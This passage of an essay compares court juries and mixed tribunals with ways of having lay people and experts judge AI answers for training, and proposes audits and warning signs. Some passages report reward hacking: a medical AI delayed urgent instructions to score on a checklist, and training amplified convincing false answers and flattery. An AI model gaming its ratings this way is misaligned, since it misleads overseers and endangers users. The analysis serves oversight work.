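A jury's decisions would seem arbitrary if the same people decided the same case differently on another day. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested for this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing participants' pseudonyms so that a group could meet again without realising it. The juries were about as consistent as individuals. Outside experiments, juries of users on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Sina Weibo cast blind votes on moderation cases, according to *Digital jurors social media communal content moderation as civic participation* (2025).

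Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, found that Facebook users saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but that people saw any process as less legitimate when they disagreed with its decision. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, therefore asked 3,000 Americans to imagine a decision they disagreed with and rate the legitimacy of different panels on a scale from 1 to 7.

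| Who decides whether a post is misleading | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Three lay people from a representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Thirty lay people from a representative pool who passed a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |

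Martel and colleagues conclude that the best lay juries were about as legitimate as experts. The ratings support this only for experts who don't talk to each other. But when respondents had to choose between two panels, they picked the best lay jury and the best expert panel about equally often. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the opposite. Enlarging the jury from 30 to 3,000 people made no further difference.

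The survey measured what people accept, not which panel gets more decisions right. It also included no panel with both lay and expert members, so it can't show whether a mixed panel would satisfy both Republicans and Democrats.

### Predicted jurors

No company could convene a jury for every comment on a large website. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed predicting what jurors would say instead. A standard system for detecting abusive comments learns from the majority's labels, so it tends to ignore groups that are small but often the targets of abuse. Jury learning has four steps:

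1. A model learns from existing data how each individual rater labels comments.
2. The developer decides who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
3. For each new comment, the system repeatedly draws raters who fit this description and predicts their labels.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict and shows how each predicted juror voted.

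In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries. Their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats, and non-binary people 31.5 times as many, as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

This shows that the choice of jurors matters, as it does in Gothenburg, but not that the new verdicts were better. A predicted juror can't change its vote after hearing a good argument, and the model may get a person's view wrong. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard system that predicts one answer for everyone. The developer has more power than any court official, since it can try different juries and keep the one whose verdicts it likes.

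The same method could reserve some seats for doctors and others for patients, and predict how each would judge. The panel would then be composed like a mixed tribunal, but its members would not discuss anything with each other.

### Asking the public what the rules should be

The public can help decide how an AI system should behave, rather than judging individual answers. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a set of written principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

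*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model was less biased than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. These tests are reassuring, but they don't measure whether the model behaved as the participants wanted.

The public constitution shaped a research model, not Anthropic's product as a whole. Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, so the participants influenced the product only where the company chose to follow them.

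OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 difficult requests. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice, without having read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time.

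OpenAI probably counted how often both put the same one of two answers first. If so, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds. The AI model had also learned from human preference data, so its reading of the Model Spec may have been closer to popular opinion than the text itself is. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

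OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher drew up proposals after reading the participants' explanations. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Model Spec's ranking closer to the participants'. The automatic method could handle more data but missed some subtle points, such as how people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

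OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but not requests to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI explained that people who judge one answer at a time can't see some risks, such as large-scale political manipulation.

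This is a good reason for expert review, but it could also justify rejecting almost anything inconvenient. South Korean judges must explain to the defendant why they depart from the jury's verdict, while OpenAI explains its decisions voluntarily. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Still, the review gives specialists a chance to catch a harmful preference before it affects the model. They had no such chance with the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery.

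*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, makes the public's reasons easier to examine. Participants in the same survey rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some of the criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some people wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context.

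A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. It is easier to use, but it mostly drops minority views, much as a majority vote does. To test whether people preferred answers that met more of the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers. Between two answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ranking placed it higher about 75% of the time.

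Hitzig and colleagues propose using the scores to find where a model departs from people's wishes, not as rules it must follow. This seems sensible, because popular criteria can conflict with safety or free inquiry. An expert reviewer can also learn from the criteria what people valued in an answer, which ordinary preference data doesn't show. The reviewer can then correct a mistaken belief without dismissing the preference altogether.

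### Agreement across political camps

On X, any approved contributor can write a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other contributors rate whether the note is helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so the Community Notes algorithm looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = m + g + h + s × v

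where m is the average rating, g is how generous the rater is, v is the rater's viewpoint, and s is how much the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, h, is the note's helpfulness once the algorithm has allowed for everything else. Nobody tells the algorithm which party a rater supports. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and it shows a note publicly only if h is high enough.

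Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. In the larger camp, 90% find note A helpful, but only 10% of the smaller camp do, so it gets 74 votes. Note B gets 70 votes, with 70% of each camp finding it helpful. Note A would therefore win a simple vote. If the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and m and g are zero, the formula gives note A a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4. Note B ranks higher, with a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant.

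This resembles the Japanese rule that a conviction needs votes from both lay and professional judges. But the groups on X are political camps, and the formula gives no extra weight to a doctor's rating of a note about vaccines.

A false note can still pass if it sounds plausible to both camps, and a correct note may never appear if one camp rejects it. Notes also need enough ratings before they appear, and the post keeps spreading in the meantime.

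Professional fact-checkers don't need to wait for votes, but there are too few of them to check everything. Martel and colleagues cite evidence that crowds can help identify misinformation, but that warning labels work better when they come from fact-checkers than from lay crowds. Facebook used to combine the two. Algorithms helped decide which posts went to paid lay reviewers and which to professional fact-checkers. In early 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced it would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States and develop its own version of Community Notes.

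AI developers could use the same formula to find answers that appeal to raters with opposing views. This should reduce political slant, but it would probably do little about flattery, which raters on both sides may enjoy.

### Who has the last word

None of the designs in the table is a true counterpart of the mixed tribunal. Only one of them, Community Notes, lets ordinary users make a public decision without a company approving each case, and the company still controls the algorithm. When companies ask the public about the rules for their AI models, the answers are only advisory.

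| Design | What lay people do | Who has the last word | Closest court form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Label selected comparisons | The rater on each label, the developer on whom to ask | Separate jury, used only in some cases |
| Codebook revision | Nothing in the 2026 study | Experts on disputed cases, AI models on the rest | Separate jury that follows a judge's instructions |
| Digital juries | Decide what happens to a post | Unsettled, since participants disagreed | Separate or advisory jury |
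| Jury learning | Supply the ratings from which a model predicts votes | The developer, who chooses the jury | Advisory jury, but with predicted jurors |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Propose rules and vote on them | Anthropic | Advisory jury |
| Collective alignment and CoVal | Rank answers and give reasons | OpenAI | Advisory jury |
| Community Notes | Write notes and rate them | Raters from opposing camps, through X's algorithm | Separate jury that needs votes from both camps |

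## How could a mixed panel for AI work, and where does the court comparison fail?

In a workable design, lay raters and expert reviewers would judge the same AI answers separately and meet only when they disagree. Some steps in this design have support from AI studies, some only from courts, and some are conjecture. The comparison with courts is weakest on training, because training adapts an AI system to the people who judge it, and nothing comparable happens to a defendant.

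| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Separate questions of fact from questions of value | Tested with AI in part |
| Choose lay raters by stratified random selection | Tested with AI in one study |
| Have both groups judge apart | Tested with AI, but with machines as advisers |
| Record everyone's reasons | Conjecture |
| Send conflicts to a joint panel | Supported only by courts |
| Let lay members speak first | Supported only by court rules, whose effect nobody has measured |
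| Require written reasons when experts override the panel | Supported only by courts |
| Publish how often members dissent and experts override | Conjecture |
| Audit answers on which the groups agree | Conjecture for AI panels, but established for medical tests |

### Facts and values

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child. Answer A is friendly and clear but gives the adult dose, while answer B is correct but curt. If lay raters choose A and experts choose B, they can settle the dispute by looking up the dose. But suppose both answers give the right dose, and A advises waiting until morning while B advises going to hospital. A doctor can estimate the risk of waiting, but medical training doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking for a night's sleep.

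Raters should therefore answer the factual questions and the value question separately before choosing an overall answer. Asking only about facts and letting a computer apply a rule to them would be cheaper, but it gives different results from asking people to apply the rule themselves. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums. Some participants said whether features such as high sugar content were present. Others read a rule against those features and said whether the item broke it.

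People were more likely to say that a meal had a forbidden feature than that it broke the rule. The share who found a violation differed between people asked about features and people asked about the rule by about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual labels also flagged more violations than people did when asked directly whether the rule was broken. A developer who uses a checklist of features to decide what is "unacceptable" may therefore build a stricter system than the raters wanted. The study did not use chatbot answers or compare lay people with experts, so giving lay people and experts different influence over facts and values remains conjecture.

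Disagreement also means different things for the two kinds of question. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend deciding in advance which disagreements count as errors and which are defensible. If doctors disagree about whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has misread the note. If they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, both opinions may be defensible, and the developer should keep both.

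### Choosing the members

Stratified random selection draws people by lot while matching the population in characteristics such as age and education. Citizens' assemblies use it, but they can't draw directly from the whole population. As *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains, organisers invite a large random sample, and an algorithm then draws the members from those who volunteer. Quotas can correct for volunteers being older than average, but not for their being more interested in the subject.

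Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried this on existing preference data. They selected 145 of 1,394 raters from several countries to form a panel that roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics. They trained one model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. An AI judge assessed the models' answers against the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 experiment and ranked the panel's model higher 61.8% of the time. The panel had supplied only a tenth of the comparisons.

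Better representation may explain only a small part of this lead. Sana and colleagues trained a third model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. In effect, this averages over all the panels the lottery could have produced. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. They drew only one panel, and only 56 of its 145 members belonged to the American part of the dataset, so its success may have been luck. A developer who uses this method should draw several panels and check that they give similar results.

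Drawing lots is less suitable for choosing experts, who need to be competent. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a selection process in which candidates work through ambiguous cases and cases with known scores. Assessors look at how carefully candidates reason, not just whether they give the expected answer. According to the paper, the whole method fails if people think the experts represent one viewpoint. The three psychiatrists who applied different but coherent standards to the same chatbot answers show why a developer would want more than one school of thought.

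### Judging apart, then together

Members of both groups should record a choice and a short reason before they learn what anyone else thinks. The experiments with AI advice suggest that this protects people from bad advice, though it may make them slower to accept good advice. The reasons would help the panel see whether a disagreement is about facts or preferences. Raters should judge answers to other people's questions, because they may be too lenient with answers that share their own mistakes.

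The developer should also keep each person's ratings, not only the average. Jha tried to compare groups of raters in two other public datasets but could not, because one had a single rater for each conversation and the other gave only combined scores.

When the groups choose opposite answers, a joint panel of, say, three lay raters and two experts could take over. The members would start with the sources, and the lay members would speak first. Everyone would then see an anonymous count of the votes they had cast beforehand, and the experts would argue for a conclusion only after that. Without the count, lay members who agree with each other might not find out in time, as can happen on a German bench. But showing it straight away could do harm, because American juries that discuss the evidence before voting tend to remember more of it and hang less often, according to Hans and colleagues.

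Letting the least expert members speak first is not always best, even in theory. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani, 2001) analyses committees whose members want to appear well informed. Whatever the speaking order, members may hide what they know and follow earlier speakers. Having more capable experts can make this problem worse and lead the committee to worse decisions. Anonymous votes cast before the meeting should reduce the problem, because nobody has to defend a reputation. However, the theory concerns people who speak openly, so it doesn't show how well anonymous voting would work.

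The panel's final vote could require a majority that includes at least one member of each group, the rule Japan's Ministry of Justice describes for sentences. Neither the lay members nor the experts could then win alone. But a Japanese court acquits if it can't reach a majority for guilt, and a panel choosing between two chatbot answers has no equivalent of an acquittal. The developer could leave comparisons that don't get the required majority out of the training data. For a vote on whether to allow a dangerous kind of answer at all, the developer needs a default, and the safer default depends on the harm.

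Experts should be able to override the panel when they expect serious harm, for example when a reassuring answer gives the wrong dose. They would have to explain each override in writing, as South Korean judges must when they depart from a jury's verdict. After five years of monitoring, a Korean review committee recommended that courts normally accept the jury's verdict, according to Hans and colleagues. That recommendation reflects confidence in the juries, but it isn't evidence that having to give reasons improved the judges' decisions.

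When lay members outvote an expert, the expert should not write the explanation of the decision, because they might sabotage it, a risk Rennig describes in German courts. In Spain, a legally qualified clerk may help jurors write their explanation, although the clerk's proper role is controversial. A mixed panel for AI could likewise have a non-voting writer draft the explanation and let the members who won the vote correct it.

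Publishing figures on a mixed panel's decisions would show outsiders whether its lay members have any influence. Norway had its last jury verdict in 2019 and now uses mixed courts in which lay members can in principle outvote the professionals, but Hans and colleagues found no evidence of how often they do. An AI developer could avoid this uncertainty by publishing how often the panel adopted each group's original choice, how often members dissented, and how often experts overrode the result. It should report questions of fact and questions of value separately, because it is more worrying if experts frequently prevail on questions of value.

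### An example with 10,000 comparisons

Suppose lay raters and experts judge the same 10,000 pairs of answers. If they choose opposite winners at Jha's rate of 9.2%, 920 pairs go to the joint panel.

This is a low estimate, because the rate comes only from comparisons on which neither pair of raters was divided, and these were probably easier. They made up only about 2,760 of every 10,000 comparisons in Jha's data, and about 254 of them had opposite winners. In the other 7,240, at least one pair was divided, so a developer would need more raters to get a clear majority on most of them, and should expect conflicts among them at least as often. If the panel also took cases in which only one group saw a tie, the rate would be 23.6%, or 2,360 of every 10,000 comparisons.

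If five members each spend ten minutes on each of the 920 conflicts, the panel takes about 770 person-hours, including about 310 from experts. Looking up disputed facts first would reduce this.

Letting one senior person decide would cost less than using a mixed panel. For part of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item and the majority decided. A senior researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three gave different labels. This is reasonable when the senior person knows the right answer, but in a conflict over values it replaces several people's preferences with one person's.

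AI models may not be able to replace the panel either. He and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4o the labels that two education experts had originally chosen and had the copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' joint decision only about half the time. Newer models might do better, but a developer would have to test them against real panels first.

### Checking the answers on which everyone agrees

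Lay raters and experts agree on the other 9,080 comparisons, but both may have made the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checks based on agreement will not remove. For example, paying everyone by the task could lead both groups to reward answers that look right at a glance.

Medical testing has long had this problem. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against estimating accuracy by using a third test to settle only the cases where two tests disagree. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, so its guidance requires a reliable check of at least some of the cases on which they agree.

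Suppose the joint panel finds that the experts were right in 600 of the 920 conflicts and the lay raters in 320. If every agreed answer is right, the experts were correct in 9,680 of 10,000 comparisons, or 96.8%. If 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, the experts' accuracy falls to about 92.3%. The panel's findings on the conflicts would be the same in both cases.

The developer should therefore have an auditor check a random sample of the agreed comparisons. If the true error rate is p, the probability that 300 random checks find no error is

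(1 − p)^300

If the error rate is about 1%, an auditor has a 5% chance of finding no error in 300 checks. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n checks with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it impossible.

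An error rate of 1% would still mean about 91 wrong answers among the 9,080. If the auditor finds one error in the 300 checks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found. These limits assume the auditor catches every error. If the auditor misses one error in five, the upper limit after 300 checks with no errors found is about 1.2%.

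Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors not see the verdict they are checking, because seeing it could influence them. They also recommend analysing high-risk cases separately from the random sample. If 180 of the agreed comparisons concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 would include only about six, so the developer would do better to check all 180.

They also use an invented example to show why a high agreement rate is not enough. Two AI judges each agree with doctors on 95 of 100 medical notes, five of which are unsafe. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other finds all five but also rejects five safe ones.

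The audit works only for errors of fact, because an auditor who disagrees on a question of value hasn't found an error. For comparisons about values, the developer could instead give some of them to a second panel, drawn in the same way, and see how often it decides differently. A high rate of disagreement would mean the result depends on who happened to be drawn, as it partly did in Gothenburg.

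### Warning signs

A panel can follow all these rules and still only approve what the experts want. The clearest sign would be that lay members change their votes only after the experts speak. But people also change their votes for good reasons, so the developer would need the wrong-advice test to tell whether lay members are deferring to the experts or learning from them.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test. Twelve experts from Taiwanese universities scored teaching videos, first without help and then while seeing an AI system's scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the scores because the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate. A developer who plants errors should tell the raters afterwards.

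| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lay votes change only after experts speak | Deference, or good expert arguments | Plant wrong advice and compare how often lay members follow it |
| Lay members rarely win, even on questions of value | Experts dominate the discussion | Compare final votes with those cast beforehand |
| Conflicts become rarer, but audits find as many errors | Raters copy each other, or the developer keeps those who agree with experts | Compare raters who stayed with those who left |
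| Nearly all overrides favour the more cautious answer, or the more profitable one | Fear of blame, or commercial pressure | Have outsiders assess a sample of the written reasons |
| The panel's ratings improve, but independent assessors see no improvement | Training has exploited the panel's weaknesses | Compare the old and new systems on unused cases |

None of these signs proves a fault. For example, conflicts could become rarer because the rating guidelines have improved, in which case the audits should find fewer errors too.

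### A defendant does not train on verdicts

AI training repeatedly adjusts a model to earn better ratings. Courts have no close equivalent, though criminals and their lawyers may learn something from past judgments. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a program that writes up medical visits and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If raters don't check for such advice, the note passes, and training on their ratings may make the omission more common. The same can happen without training if a team tries many sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest score.

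They also describe a study in which a medical system earned points for each item on a checklist. The system learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and made up the lost points with additional advice. After training, its answers were less appropriate than before, judged by physician-written criteria that the researchers had not used in training.

A low error rate before training is therefore no guarantee afterwards. Suppose convincing but false answers make up 1% of what a system writes, and the reward model scores them half a point higher than true ones. With the amplification formula of Shapira and colleagues and a training strength of β = 5, the odds of a false answer after training are

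(0.01 / 0.99) × e^(5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12

or a share of about 11%. The developer has to repeat the audit on answers that the trained system writes.

Because of this difference, the developer also needs a second group of assessors whose judgments are never used in training. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent assessors compare the new system with the old one on cases that nobody used in development, without knowing which system wrote which answer. The developer should set the standard for acceptance in advance. Once it uses the results to guide further changes, these cases are no longer independent either, so it needs new cases or strict limits on how often it looks at the results.

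If the developer already knows about a bias, it can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a system agree with users' mistakes more often. In the simple case where every agreeing answer scores d points higher than a correction, the penalty is d points, which cancels the lead. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, because the system may learn to evade an unreliable one during training. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

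### Other differences from a court

Courts decide one case at a time, while developers combine thousands of ratings. An American jury's verdict doesn't bind later juries, but a panel's choice between two answers can influence how the reward model scores many similar ones, so it works more like a precedent. This makes written reasons more useful than in most trials, because the developer can turn them into guidelines. A court also has to impose a single sentence, but a developer who combines ratings doesn't need a single winner on questions of value. If 60 of 100 people prefer the answer that advises waiting until morning, the training data can keep the 60–40 split.

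A trial also has a prosecution and a defence, each with a reason to find weaknesses in the other's case, whereas nobody argues for a chatbot's answer. On a joint panel, the experts would probably both explain the evidence and vote, which would give them even more influence than a presiding judge who has to hear both sides. The developer could assign someone to make the best case for each answer. These advocates should mainly supply sources, because lay raters in the study by Jain and colleagues benefited from quoted evidence but did worse when they saw bad reasoning with a wrong verdict. The idea that advocates would improve a panel's decisions is conjecture.

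Unlike courts, developers can check some answers with certainty. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the arithmetic of a dose does not require a judge's opinion. The panel should not spend time deciding such questions, but developers can use them as test items to learn how much weight each group's votes deserve on similar factual questions.

The developer usually chooses the panel, pays it, writes its guidelines and decides what to do with the result. It is like a party to a lawsuit that appoints and can replace the judges. German courts tend to reappoint lay judges who resemble the professionals, and a developer might similarly keep the raters who agree with its experts and consider this quality control.

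An outside organisation could draw the panel, set fixed terms and pay the members. The developer could still object to a rater who doesn't read the answers, but not to one who merely disagrees. The developer should commit to a panel before seeing the results, since otherwise it could have several drawn and keep the one with the most convenient results. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outside organiser changes what lay raters decide.

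### The case for not mixing the groups

The best argument against a joint panel of lay people and experts is that neither questions of fact nor questions of value seem to need one. On a question of fact, a developer can measure each group's accuracy and combine their separate votes with the best weights, without a meeting. On a question of value, expertise doesn't entitle anyone to extra votes.

Discussion also makes agreement less informative, since lay raters who agree with the experts after an hour of discussion may have given in rather than been persuaded. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even AI judges may converge on a wrong answer when they deliberate. If lay members prevail as rarely as German lay judges do, a developer could spend 770 hours on a panel and get little more than the experts' original opinions.

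Experts could inform lay raters without voting, somewhat as legal advisers inform English magistrates. For the child with a fever, a doctor would write down the risk of waiting and cite the evidence, without recommending either answer. The lay raters would then choose, but the experts could block a dangerous answer if they gave reasons.

This arrangement is simpler and easier to test, but it works less well when facts and values are hard to separate. The doctor's summary may leave out something that matters to parents, such as how far away the hospital is, and nobody would ask about it. Discussion can also improve accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI reviewers rated 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Ratings that groups of three agreed on after discussion predicted the human reviewers' verdicts better than the average of separate ratings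 from the same number of reviewers. But these groups had no lay members who might defer to an expert, and a human reviewer's verdict may be wrong.

The evidence favours separate judging as the normal procedure, with the joint panel as an experiment. A developer could randomly send half of the 920 conflicts to joint panels and half to lay raters with a written expert summary, then compare the accuracy of the two methods on conflicts where the right answer later becomes known. If all 460 conflicts in each half had a known answer and both methods were right about 75% to 80% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be between five and six percentage points. A smaller advantage would take more conflicts to detect, and might not be worth the experts' time.
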